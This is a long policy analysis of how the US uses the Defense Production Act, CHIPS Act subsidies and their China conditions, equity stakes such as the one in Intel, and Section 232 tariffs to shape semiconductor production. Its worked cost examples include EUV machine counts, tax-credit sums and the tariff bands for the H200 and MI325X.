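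Title I could do more to increase capacity if the government applied ratings to the equipment for a new fab. President Nixon set a precedent in 1974 when he gave the builders of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline priority for key materials. The regulations generally require special permission from the Commerce Department to put a rating on production equipment. With that permission, an American fab that makes chips for weapons could get its etching machines sooner and open earlier, but another fab would get its machines later, possibly one in Taiwan or South Korea that also supplies American customers. The benefit would be smallest when toolmakers have spare capacity, for instance because export controls have reduced their orders from China.

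### Paying for new capacity

Title III is the part of the Act designed to increase production, and companies can decline its money. Section 301 covers loan guarantees, under which the government promises to repay a lender if the borrower can't. Section 302 covers direct loans. Section 303 covers purchases, subsidies and purchase commitments, in which the government agrees to buy something a company has yet to produce.

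A purchase commitment could suit a company that has a new chip plant and worries about finding customers, because the company could show the commitment to its lenders. The commitment would cost the government little if other customers bought the chips. Yet agencies rarely use any tool except grants. Schadlow counts 28 grants in the 2025 financial year and no use of the other tools. Between 2018 and 2024, the government made one direct loan under the Act and guaranteed no loans.

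Before using section 303, the President must determine that the product is essential to national defence, that American industry can't be expected to supply it in time without help, and that the proposed aid is the most practical and cost-effective solution. The President can't delegate this decision. The government must also tell Congress about the shortfall, and needs an act of Congress to spend more than $50 million in total on addressing it. Loans and guarantees above $50 million require only written notice.

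The President can waive several of these requirements in a national emergency, or to prevent a shortfall that would severely harm national defence. Presidents have done so fairly regularly, according to the Congressional Research Service. President Biden waived them in February 2023 for certain supply chains, and President Trump did so in April 2026 for several energy projects. The $50 million threshold has therefore restrained Presidents less than it appears to.

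Much of the money comes from the DPA Fund, an account at the Treasury. Money in the Fund generally doesn't expire, which is unusual in the federal budget and useful for factories that take years to build. But the Fund may keep at most $750 million in uncommitted money at the end of each fiscal year, not counting money Congress provided that year. Any excess goes back to the Treasury. A bill before Congress, H.R. 7688, would raise the limit to $2 billion.

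The price of EUV machines gives an idea of how much these sums could do for the chip industry:

| Money carried over | Machines at $150 million each | Machines at $400 million each |
|---|---|---|
| $750 million (current limit) | 5 | 1, with $350 million left over |
| $2 billion (proposed limit) | 13, with $50 million left over | 5 |

The current limit thus covers roughly two to five machines, and the proposed limit would cover roughly five to thirteen. Neither is enough to build a leading-edge fab, which costs well over $10 billion and needs many other kinds of equipment.

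The cap limits only what the government can carry over from one year to the next, and Congress can provide far more for immediate use. For 2027 the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for DPA activities, enough in principle for 76 to 200 EUV machines. The main purposes the Congressional Research Service mentions are chemicals, critical materials, and missiles and munitions.

Past awards have been much smaller. Between 2018 and 2024, agencies made 222 Title III investments worth about $3.2 billion, an average of about $14 million each. Even the cheapest EUV machine costs ten times as much. Agencies can also take a long time to spend the money. At one point in fiscal year 2025, they had committed only about 18 percent of the $2 billion available.

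The recipients must be "domestic sources", which means businesses in the United States or Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom. The government could therefore help an American fab buy an EUV machine, but it couldn't pay ASML to expand its factory in the Netherlands. If ASML's production limits the number of new fabs, subsidies to American buyers would mostly help them outbid other customers.

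### Surveys and agreements between competitors

Section 705 of Title VII lets the government require companies to answer questions about what they can produce. BIS has carried out more than 75 industry studies since 1986, including one on microelectronics in 2023. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on 3D printing for defence production, according to a release carried by Newsroom America.

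Surveys are valuable in the chip industry because buyers often can't see beyond their direct suppliers. A carmaker may know who sells it a control unit but not which fab made the chips inside. Surveys improve supply only if officials act on the answers, and Schadlow found it difficult to connect past surveys to any later use of the Act to fix the weaknesses they had identified.

Title VII also allows competitors to plan together with the government and protects them under antitrust law when they do. This could matter a great deal for memory chips, because Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix control about 95 percent of the supply. If they met privately to decide which customers should get fewer chips, they would risk prosecution. Under a Title VII voluntary agreement, they could discuss how to keep hospitals or arms makers supplied.

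The President must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) reported that President Trump made such a finding on 11 June 2026 in a memorandum on weapons production. The memorandum identified rocket motors and guidance systems among the main bottlenecks. Guidance systems contain chips, but the memorandum did not set up an agreement for the chip industry.

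Voluntary agreements are rare because the process is slow. Only three were made between 2018 and 2024. The department in charge must involve the attorney general, the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission before anyone drafts the details. Some caution is reasonable for memory chips, since several of the largest makers took part in a price-fixing cartel around 2000.

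### Plans, questions and circuit boards, 2021 to 2023

Congress has at least once asked for a plan to use the Act for chips. The defence law that took effect on 1 January 2021 gave the President 180 days to submit a plan for any use of Title III to create or improve American production of microelectronics. The provision, now in the U.S. Code under the title *Defense Production Act of 1950 Efforts*, made any such use depend on funding and on a determination that the technology was essential and American capacity insufficient. It did not require the President to spend anything. It is unclear whether the President submitted the plan, which was due by the end of June 2021.

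A chip shortage was stopping car assembly lines when Senators Rubio and Coons, in their *Letter to President Joe Biden*, urged the President to invoke the Defense Production Act, calling this "a fast and appropriate policy response". Ordering fabs to favour carmakers would have left fewer chips for other buyers. The senators also saw a longer-term role for Congress, which later provided much larger sums through the CHIPS Act.

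The Biden administration used the Act mainly as a threat to obtain information. In September 2021 the Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers about inventories, orders and bottlenecks, with answers due by 8 November. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the department had ways to compel companies that withheld information. TSMC and other foreign chipmakers worried about revealing their customers' secrets. Most of the large companies answered, and TSMC said it had not disclosed data about individual customers.

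The answers showed that the typical buyer's stock of the chips in question had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021, so a brief stoppage at one fab could close a car plant. The threat probably worked more because companies wanted good relations with the department than because of the penalties. Under section 705, a court can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for refusing to answer, and can also impose up to a year in prison.

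In March 2023 President Biden made a section 303 determination on printed circuit boards and advanced packaging. Circuit boards connect chips to one another and to the rest of a device, while advanced packaging joins the dies of an AI accelerator. The determination addressed a weakness in the supply chain, because a new American fab does little to reduce dependence on Asia if its chips must be packaged there. Foreign circuit boards could also contain hidden security flaws.

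The Defense Department then awarded about $96 million to three companies for circuit boards and related microelectronics. These awards are the clearest example of the government using Title III for the chip supply chain, but they totalled less than the price of one EUV machine. That amount could pay for a significant expansion by makers of specialised military boards, but it could have little effect on the packaging of commercial AI chips.

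### Proposals and threats in 2026

The memory shortage of 2026 created new reasons to consider using the Act. CSIS cites estimates that data centres would use between 50 and 70 percent of all memory chips that year. The three main suppliers favoured high-bandwidth memory over ordinary memory. *Action Needed to Avoid Memory Loss*, by the CGP, a trade group for federal contractors, reported that commercial prices for DRAM had risen by more than 500 percent. The shortage also affected companies that supply the government.

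On 14 April Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio asked the Commerce Department to work with Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix until American carmakers had all the memory they needed. His letter did not mention the DPA. The headline of his office's announcement, *Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad* (2026), went further than the letter by calling for limits on foreign sales.

Title I could support such limits. It lets the government allocate scarce goods directly as well as rate individual contracts, and FEMA used the allocation power during the pandemic to keep protective medical equipment in the country. But an export ban can only hold back goods that are already in the country, and according to Moreno's own letter, Samsung and SK Hynix make no memory in the United States and Micron makes very little. A ban would therefore keep few chips at home, and it could give South Korea a reason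 to put its own buyers first.

In the summer, nine industry associations asked the government to make sure that companies selling to consumers received a share of existing memory production. They also wanted new capacity in the United States and allied countries. None of the remedies CSIS lists uses the DPA, even though an allocation order would be the most direct way to redistribute chips within the United States.

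The chip industry opposed broad intervention. *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (Deutscher, 2026) described a letter in which SEMI, an association of chipmakers and their suppliers, warned against measures that "distort pricing or capacity decisions". SEMI preferred tax relief on consumer electronics and long-term purchase contracts. Its members include the three memory makers, which profit from high prices and so had an obvious interest in avoiding intervention. SEMI was still right that redistribution would not end the shortage. The industry expected to expand capacity by 19 percent a year, which would double it in about four years, and Micron's new Idaho fabs could not open before 2027.

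Long-term contracts mostly favour buyers that can afford to commit early, such as large cloud companies. A government purchase commitment under section 303 could give a supplier similar certainty of sales while reserving part of its output for defence. It would work best if Congress funded it for several years at once, which Congress has rarely done.

After Jensen Huang lost his position as Nvidia's chief executive, Pentagon leaders wanted the board to reinstate him. In November 2026 they discussed using the DPA as leverage, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, which cited the Washington Post. This use of the Act would have been unrelated to any shortage. A Pentagon official denied the account and said that neither Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nor his senior staff had proposed this.

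The Act doesn't let a President choose a company's chief executive. But an administration official told the Washington Post that the government could use it to push Nvidia towards less profitable military work. Enough rated orders might do that without increasing the chip supply, as in the example of the 100,000 accelerators. Nvidia regained Huang without any known use of the Act, so the legal limits of such a threat remain untested.

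### The expiry date

Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for five years and sometimes for one. It has occasionally missed the deadline, and the most recent lapse known to the Congressional Research Service was in October and November 2025.

The administration continued to use the Act after the September deadline. On 8 October it announced up to $150 million in Title III funding for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported further money for a gas pipeline. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported on 23 October that the President had officially determined that energy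 production shortfalls were a risk to national defence.

It is unclear what legal authority the administration relied on. A temporary funding law the President signed on 2 September keeps the government open until 11 December 2026 and extends several other expiring powers. Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, names several of these powers, but not the DPA. The law may have extended the Act in a provision Smith doesn't mention, or Congress may have extended it in another law. If the extension is in the temporary law, the Act could lapse again on 11 December.

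Some powers would survive a lapse in the Act. The provisions on voluntary agreements and protection from lawsuits have no expiry date, and the government could still carry out contracts it had already signed. New rated orders and new Title III awards would require the Act to be in force. The October determination on oil therefore suggests that the administration believed Title III was still available, though it may have been wrong.

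Even a short lapse in the Defense Production Act could harm chip supply. A company deciding whether to build a plant may not trust an offer of government help if the authority to complete the deal could expire during negotiations.

### Whether to strengthen the Act

Schadlow argues for a stronger and more focused Act. Under her proposal, agencies would use loan guarantees and purchase commitments instead of relying on grants, in order to attract private investment. She also calls for more technical expertise, faster contracts and simpler rules for voluntary agreements. One expert she cites recommends that the Pentagon make most award decisions within three months.

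She acknowledges that no comprehensive study has measured the Act's effect on the defence industry, but she takes the country's continuing problems with chip production, shipbuilding and critical minerals as a sign that it has not built lasting capacity. She thinks this is because officials have spent the money without a long-term plan. She may be right, but the same problems could also mean that small awards can't overcome the cost advantages of Asian factories, in which case better management would achieve little.

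In *The Defense Production Act*, Colin Grabow (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the Act has turned from a wartime measure into a general means for Presidents of both parties to subsidise favoured industries. Recent uses support him. Since 2021 the government has used the Act for baby formula, solar panels, gas pipelines and oil refineries. Chips are more closely connected to weapons than most of these, but that doesn't make every chip subsidy worthwhile, and a broad definition of defence makes it hard for Congress to object when the case for a subsidy is weak.

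H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, responds to both kinds of criticism. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026, but as of mid-August it had no companion bill in the Senate. It would renew the Act until 30 September 2031 and make the following changes:

| | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for rated orders | The President considers them necessary or appropriate for national defence | They must address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency |
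| Who makes section 303 determinations | The President | A member of the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of agency heads |
| Large section 303 projects | Act of Congress above $50 million, unless the President waives it | Notice to Congress above $100 million, with no waiver |
| Length of a subsidy | No limit | One year, with renewals of up to 180 days |
| Government shareholdings | The Act doesn't mention them | Less than 15 percent of a company |

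The new condition on rated orders could make it harder to use the Act as a threat against a company like Nvidia. How much harder depends on how closely an order must relate to a national emergency. Dozens of these emergencies are in force at any time, many about foreign sanctions, and a President might declare another. A strict reading could also cause trouble for the Pentagon, which places rated orders for ordinary military supplies every day.

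The changes to section 303 would make a large chip project easier to approve without a waiver. Currently, the government would need an act of Congress to pay for a $400 million EUV machine in an American fab, unless the President waived the requirement. Under the bill, officials would only have to make the determination and notify two congressional committees. But the one-year limit on subsidies would be a problem, because a fab takes several years to build and needs support until it has enough customers.

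The limit on shareholdings is a response to a July 2025 deal in which the Defense Department agreed under section 303 to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, an American mining company. The Act doesn't explicitly authorise the government to buy shares. H.R. 7688 would allow such purchases but require officials to show that the company can't raise the money privately on reasonable terms, and to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible.

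The bill would also let the government pay companies in NATO countries and other major allies to produce critical minerals. It has no similar provision for chips or chipmaking equipment. A Dutch company that processed gallium could therefore qualify for American support, while ASML's Dutch factory could not.

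## The CHIPS Act: subsidies that limit expansion in China

Awards under the Defense Production Act have averaged about $14 million, far too little to build a fab. In the CHIPS Act of 2022, Congress provided money on the scale fabs require, and Intel alone won almost $7.9 billion. A company that takes a grant must limit its chipmaking in China for ten years. The Act can therefore influence where a foreign chipmaker builds its next fab, which export law doesn't directly control.

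### Grants and a tax credit

The Act provided $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. The Commerce Department can award grants and make or guarantee loans. Foreign companies qualify if they spend the money in the United States. Commerce normally pays a grant in instalments, each after the company proves it has reached a milestone, such as installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. The company has to finance the work itself until each instalment arrives.

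The awards usually cover a modest part of a project's cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 40 projects in *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025). Their awards ranged from 4.6 to 38.8 percent of expected capital costs, with a median of 14.2 percent.

For most projects, a separate tax credit is worth more. It applies to investment in factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment. Congress set it at 25 percent in 2022 and raised it to 35 percent in 2025. Suppose that a fab costs $20 billion and that all of the spending qualifies:

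award at the median share = 14.2% × $20 billion ≈ $2.8 billion

tax credit = 35% × $20 billion = $7 billion

The company would recover about $9.8 billion, nearly half the cost. At the old rate it would have recovered $7.8 billion.

The credit is available only for projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). In July, the report listed an extension among the options for Congress. In this example, a company that broke ground a month late would lose $7 billion, so it has a strong reason to start before it has found enough customers or workers. Shortages of customers and workers have already delayed several fabs.

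### The conditions on China

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that runs the programme, turned the Act's conditions into detailed limits in *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). For ten years after an award, the recipient and its corporate group may not significantly expand chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The ban covers fabs, packaging plants and silicon wafer production. It doesn't cover factories for chipmaking equipment, so a toolmaker with a grant could still enlarge a plant in China.

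How much a company may add depends on the plant:

- A fab that already makes advanced chips may gain at most 5 percent in capacity from new cleanrooms or other added space.
- A fab that already makes older chips may gain just under 10 percent.
- A new or more heavily expanded fab for older chips must sell mainly to the local market. At least 85 percent of its output, by value, must end up in products that people use in that country.

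NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the 5 and 10 percent limits are totals for the whole decade and that building a new fab counts as an expansion.

NIST separated older from advanced memory chips at the same point as BIS's 2022 export rules, but it set a stricter limit for logic chips. Logic chips with flat transistors count as older only if the transistors' gates, the parts that switch them on and off, are at least 28 nm long. A fab making flat transistors with 22 nm gates would count as advanced under the CHIPS Act but not under the export rules. Companies asked NIST to match the export rules. NIST refused because a chipmaker could then improve its 28 nm process slightly and expand production of the new version in China.

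Officials had a commercial reason for limiting even old technology. They feared that recipients would add to a glut of cheap older chips from China, which could ruin American fabs and leave the US military dependent on Chinese supply. BIS, by contrast, has justified its equipment rules mainly by how advanced chips can help the Chinese military.

Recipients also may not knowingly do joint research on sensitive technology with a "foreign entity of concern", or license such technology to one. The term covers any company based in China, any company at least 25 percent owned by such companies or the Chinese government, and everyone on the Entity List. NIST allowed work on technical standards, customer support, and research within a corporate group. It refused to exempt fundamental research or published information, since joint work could still build on published results.

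The ban goes beyond export control. One company asked NIST to limit it to technology that falls under American export law, but NIST declined because recipients also operate abroad, where that law may not apply. A recipient could therefore lose its grant over a project for which it needed no export licence.

A company that breaks either condition must repay the whole award. NIST believes the Act leaves it no discretion over repayment in joint research cases, but for expansions, Commerce can instead negotiate a "mitigation agreement" that reduces the security risk. Companies must report planned expansions in advance, and a company that abandons its plan after an unfavourable ruling keeps its grant.

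### A company with fabs in both countries

Suppose a foreign chipmaker accepts a $1 billion grant for a fab in Texas. The company also has two fabs, both in China. One is an advanced memory fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, and the other is an older logic fab that starts 40,000. These numbers are invented. The table shows what the company is allowed to add in China over the next ten years.

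| Plant in China | Capacity at the time of the award | Permitted addition |
|---|---|---|
| Existing advanced fab | 1.2 million wafers a year | Up to 60,000 wafers a year |
| Existing older fab | 480,000 wafers a year | Just under 48,000 wafers a year |
| New advanced fab | None | None |
| New fab for older chips | None | Any amount that passes the 85 percent test |

The grant's limit on the advanced fab covers only capacity that comes from added space, which NIST measures in wafers. The company could therefore install faster machines in the existing cleanroom, or adopt a process that fits 30 percent more memory on each wafer, without using any of its allowance. The export rules restrict such upgrades more than the grant does, because BIS has said since August 2025 that it does not intend to license American equipment for expanding or upgrading foreign-owned fabs in China.

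NIST bases the 85 percent test on where people use the finished products, which makes it harder to pass than a test based on where the chips are sold. Suppose the company builds a new fab in China that produces $1 billion of older chips a year, and sells $900 million of them to Chinese phone makers. If the phone makers export a quarter of the phones containing those chips, only $675 million of the chips stay in China. To reach $850 million, the phone makers would have to sell more than 94 percent of those phones in China. Chipmakers objected that they often can't trace their products through a chain of distributors. NIST answered that they could develop ways to do so.

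If the company broke the rules, it would owe the government $1 billion. It might accept that if it expected to earn more from the Chinese fab, so the threat of repayment deters companies with large grants much more than those with small ones. The smallest award, to the power-chip maker Powerex, is $3 million. However, the tax credit carries a similar ban, and the company could lose that money too. If the $1 billion grant covered 14.2 percent of the Texas fab's costs, the median share, the fab would cost about $7 billion and earn a credit of about $2.5 billion.

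### What the money had built by 2026

By 15 July 2026 Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). By April it had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42 percent of what it had awarded at that point. Intel received $7.9 billion of this, largely because Commerce had dropped Intel's milestones. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion of the $23.3 billion awarded to them, or 22 percent.

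Those companies had completed 24 milestones, about half by the expected date and all by the contractual deadline. Of the 125 that remained, nine were behind schedule, though none had passed its deadline. Commerce set the deadlines later than the expected dates, so meeting every deadline isn't strong evidence of speed.

In June 2025, Commerce certified the first finished project, an Arizona fab for leading-edge logic chips. It also considers all six of Intel's projects complete, because an August 2025 amendment redefined completion as spending an amount equal to the award. One of the six is in Ohio, where Intel doesn't expect to open its fab until 2030.

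Several other companies have changed their schedules. The table gives the dates the Congressional Research Service reported for the planned start of production or, for Micron and Intel, the planned opening.

| Fab | First plan | Revised plan | Main reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Phoenix fab | 2024 | 2025 | Too few skilled workers |
| TSMC, second Phoenix fab | 2026 | 2027, after a slip to 2028 | Doubts about funding, then strong demand for AI chips |
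| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Wait for federal money |
| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies, environmental review |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Weak demand |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 | Move to another site |

Congress later exempted some of the funded projects from environmental review. Micron still needed a review because it planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands. Construction at the site began in January 2026.

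As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no factory award that Commerce had publicly withdrawn or reduced. Intel warned in July 2025 that it might cancel its Ohio fab if it couldn't find more customers, but was still building it in June 2026. About ten companies with preliminary agreements, including Wolfspeed and Microchip, were still waiting for final awards.

Most of the published figures on jobs are forecasts. In one document, Commerce estimates that one company's projects will create more than 14,000 jobs over two decades. The Semiconductor Industry Association projected that 67,000, or 58 percent, of the industry's new jobs between 2023 and 2030 would go unfilled for lack of qualified people. If workers are that scarce, some of the new fabs will hire from existing ones, and employment will grow by less than the companies' totals. By July 2025, Commerce had promised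 13 companies $296 million for training and similar programmes, and by April 2026 it had paid out $11.2 million.

Commerce expects the funded projects to raise the American share of leading-edge logic production from zero in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030. GAO took this estimate from the awards as they stood in July 2025, the month before Commerce released Intel from its milestones. Intel's Ohio fab will contribute little by 2030 even if it opens on time, because a new fab needs time to reach full production. TSMC's decision to speed up in Arizona would raise the American share. Intel has no obligation to help reach the 20 percent, so the figure is best read as a target.

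### What companies would have built anyway

Hiring provides the most direct evidence on whether the subsidy changed companies' behaviour. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that chipmakers began hiring in anticipation of federal money in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. If so, comparing the years before and after the CHIPS Act would understate its effect, because some of the hiring it prompted came before the law. But a severe chip shortage also gave companies reason to hire in 2021, so the finding depends on how well the paper's method separates the two causes.

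Company announcements are harder to interpret. GlobalFoundries committed to a second fab in New York in July 2021, and Samsung announced its Texas fab that November, both before the Act became law. The companies might have built without a subsidy, or they might have expected one because the bill was already before Congress. Local media reported that GlobalFoundries was waiting for the Act to pass before submitting construction plans, and Samsung reportedly pressed officials to release the money sooner. Companies that needed a subsidy would do this, but so would companies that only wanted one and knew a delay would worry politicians.

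The subsidies may have influenced where Intel and TSMC chose to build, but they had little effect on when the companies finished, which depended more on customer demand. Intel won the largest grant but postponed its Ohio fab by four years because demand was weak. TSMC sped up its second Arizona fab because customers wanted more AI chips.

Commerce also didn't make need for the subsidy a formal criterion for the biggest projects. GAO lists six criteria that officials used to select chip fabs, and need is not among them, though it is a criterion for materials and equipment projects under a second round of funding. Officials did study companies' expected costs and profits when they decided how much to pay.

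The policy's cost per additional fab depends heavily on how many fabs companies would have built anyway. Ten of the $20 billion fabs described earlier, with $9.8 billion in support each, would receive $98 billion in total. If the subsidies caused eight of them to be built, the government would have paid about $12 billion for each additional fab. If they caused only five, it would have paid almost $20 billion for each, in effect buying the whole fab for a private company. There isn't enough evidence yet to say which case is closer to the truth.

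### Renegotiated awards

In March 2025 President Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the Act and argued that tariffs were a better way to make companies build. Congress instead raised the tax credit. Commerce began renegotiating the awards, and by April 2026 it had amended those of 14 companies. Some amendments removed requirements to help employees with childcare. Another let a company delay completion of two projects by two years so that it could add a third that would open sooner.

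Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that federal funding of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron got below that level by promising to invest more, not by giving up any money, and Micron received an extra $275 million. To bring its $6.6 billion in direct funding below 4 percent, TSMC would have had to plan on investing more than

$6.565 billion ÷ 0.04 ≈ $164 billion

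This looks like a much better deal for the government, but the calculation leaves out the tax credit, which grows with a company's investment. If all $164 billion qualified, the credit would cost the Treasury about $57 billion, more than the Act's entire $39 billion for factories. The actual cost will be lower, because fabs begun after 2026 don't qualify under current law. Companies can also change a plan of that size later, whereas the extra grant to Micron was a firm commitment.

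The new awards have gone mostly to other parts of the supply chain. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Commerce gave five more companies a total of $765 million in direct funding. About 70 percent of the money went to three companies that mine or refine minerals or make magnets. The other two, Bosch and Powerex, make chips that control electrical power, not chips for training AI models.

### The government's stake in Intel

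In August 2025 Intel gave the government 9.9 percent of its shares in return for $8.9 billion. The money came from two awards Intel had already won: $5.7 billion still unpaid under the CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a related programme to supply advanced chips for defence. President Trump said the United States had paid nothing for the shares, which he valued at about $11 billion.

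The government did give something up, though. Intel had won the $5.7 billion but not yet earned it, because the payments depended on progress at its fabs. GAO found that Commerce removed all the remaining milestones and no longer requires Intel to report on them. Given the delay in Ohio, Intel might have waited years for some of this money. The deal gave Intel the cash immediately, and the government gave up its main means of making sure that the fabs get built. (The limits on expansion in China come from the Act itself, so the deal should not have removed them.)

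Court documents suggest that Intel had little choice. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) relays WIRED's reporting on how officials dealt with the board. Early that month, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. A Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, then warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary given to Intel's directors, Shapiro acknowledged that they could refuse, but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also urged Intel to think about how much the administration's support could help it, for example in its dealings with customers. According to the minutes of the board meeting, the directors did not find the proposed terms attractive, but they approved the deal two days later.

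Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued in a Delaware federal court in April 2026 (*Paisner v. Tan et al*, Justia, 2026). He alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Both sides could be right, since a company can improve the terms of a deal it doesn't feel free to refuse. A hearing was due on 10 December 2026.

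Formally, the government's stake in Intel was a condition for receiving federal money. But Intel had already won its award, and its directors had reason to fear losing more than the money if they refused.

### xLight and the research money

Commerce has also changed how it spends the Act's $11 billion for research. By July 2026 it had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion. Most of this was for Natcast, a non-profit that was to run a national research centre. Commerce cancelled Natcast's funding because it concluded that the organisation's creation had violated federal law. Natcast had promised $825 million to a facility in New York where companies across the industry could have shared EUV equipment. GAO estimated that the change resulted in at least two years of lost planning time and $64.1 million in closing costs, and found no detailed plan for replacing the centre.

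Instead, Commerce has begun to invest in individual companies in return for shares. In June 2026 it completed a $150 million award to the start-up xLight, which is developing a new light source for EUV lithography. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* describes the planned prototype as a free-electron laser. This type of laser accelerates electrons to nearly the speed of light and sends them past rows of magnets that make them swerve from side to side. The swerving electrons emit light, so the laser doesn't need the tin droplets that ASML's source uses. According to an earlier NIST announcement, the government would receive $150 million of equity in xLight.

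The investment could strengthen both domestic chip production and export controls. If xLight's light source outperformed ASML's, American fabs could print wafers faster, and the United States would control another part that EUV machines need. But Washington already has some of this leverage because ASML develops its light sources in San Diego. TechChannel News' *US to invest $150m in xLight for next-generation chip manufacturing* reports that xLight's source is meant to work with tools from ASML or a future rival. No such rival sells EUV machines, and xLight is building only the light source, so it would need ASML's cooperation to reach a chipmaker.

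The sum is also small compared with the more than €6 billion ASML spent on EUV research. It pays for a prototype, and ASML's history suggests many years could pass before a fab can rely on the result.

### Whether the government should own shares in chipmakers

Supporters of the Intel deal can point to the profit. The government's 433.3 million shares were worth about $24 billion in early November 2026, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). That is $15 billion more than the grants it exchanged for them, whereas an ordinary grant would have earned nothing. But the shares had been worth $61 billion in June, and the government could not sell such a large stake quickly without driving down the price.

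There is also a strategic argument for the deal, which lets the government buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company stops owning at least 51 percent of its manufacturing business. With shares worth about $55 in November, this would be expensive for the other shareholders. Intel's finance chief said the purpose was to discourage a sale. This matters if the United States needs an American-owned maker of advanced chips as well as TSMC's fabs in Arizona. But keeping Intel in the business doesn't oblige it to build anything, whereas the original milestones did.

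Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service warn of inefficiency, politicisation and favouritism. Favouritism is a plausible risk because Commerce now owns part of Intel and also regulates its competitors. BIS, part of Commerce, decides whether Samsung and TSMC may send American equipment to their fabs in China. Even if officials ignore the department's Intel shares in these decisions, a company that loses a licence may suspect otherwise, and so may an allied government whose cooperation on export controls the United States needs.

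The public could have received part of the companies' profits without owning shares. For 27 of the first 40 projects, Commerce had negotiated agreements under which a company pays back part of its profits if they exceed a set level. Commerce designed the agreements mainly to make companies forecast their profits honestly, since a company that gave a low forecast to get a larger grant might have to pay later. The agreements would have raised much less than the Intel shares have gained, but they gave officials no stake in one chipmaker's success over another's. Commerce has since dropped them for two projects.

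The deal may also make future grants less effective. Intel had a signed award, and the government reopened it nine months later. But GlobalFoundries, another recipient, said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it. A chipmaker planning a fab that will take five years to build now has to consider whether the next administration will honour the terms of its grant, and may want a larger subsidy to make up for the risk.

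## Chip tariffs and the demand to produce in the United States

A CHIPS grant pays a company to build in the United States. President Trump has argued that a tariff could get the same fab built without federal money. In January 2026 he put a 25 percent tariff on a few advanced chips and threatened a much broader one, which he had not imposed as of 6 December 2026.

### What the investigation found

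The Commerce Department opened its Section 232 investigation in April 2025 and sent its report to the President on 22 December. The proclamation of 14 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), gives the findings. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but "fully manufactures" only about 10 percent of those it needs. Commerce concluded that imports of chips, chipmaking equipment and products containing chips threaten national security.

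The Commerce Department's reasons go well beyond weapons, because power grids, phone networks and pacemakers depend on chips, as do radar and missile guidance. The department also found that the United States makes too few advanced lithography and etching tools. Two American companies, Lam Research and Applied Materials, are among the world's leading makers of etching tools, but Section 232 deals with where goods are made, not who owns the maker, and Applied Materials has assembled some of its equipment in South Korea.

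Commerce recommended acting in two phases. In the first, the government would negotiate with foreign suppliers and impose tariffs on a "very narrow category" of chips. In the second, after the negotiations ended, it would impose broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with an offset programme to reduce them for companies that invest in American chip production. The President adopted the first phase and said he might consider the second.

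### A tariff aimed at two chips

The 25 percent tariff took effect on 15 January 2026. It applies to logic chips, and to products containing them, that fall within one of two technical bands:

| | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| First band | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Second band | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip with more memory than the H100, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is therefore

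989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Nvidia's H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, falls in the first band. AMD's MI325X, with a total processing performance of about 20,900, falls in the second. Supply Chain Dive reported that the White House named both chips as examples. Nvidia's newer B200 has a total processing performance of about 36,000, far above either band, so the tariff does not cover it.

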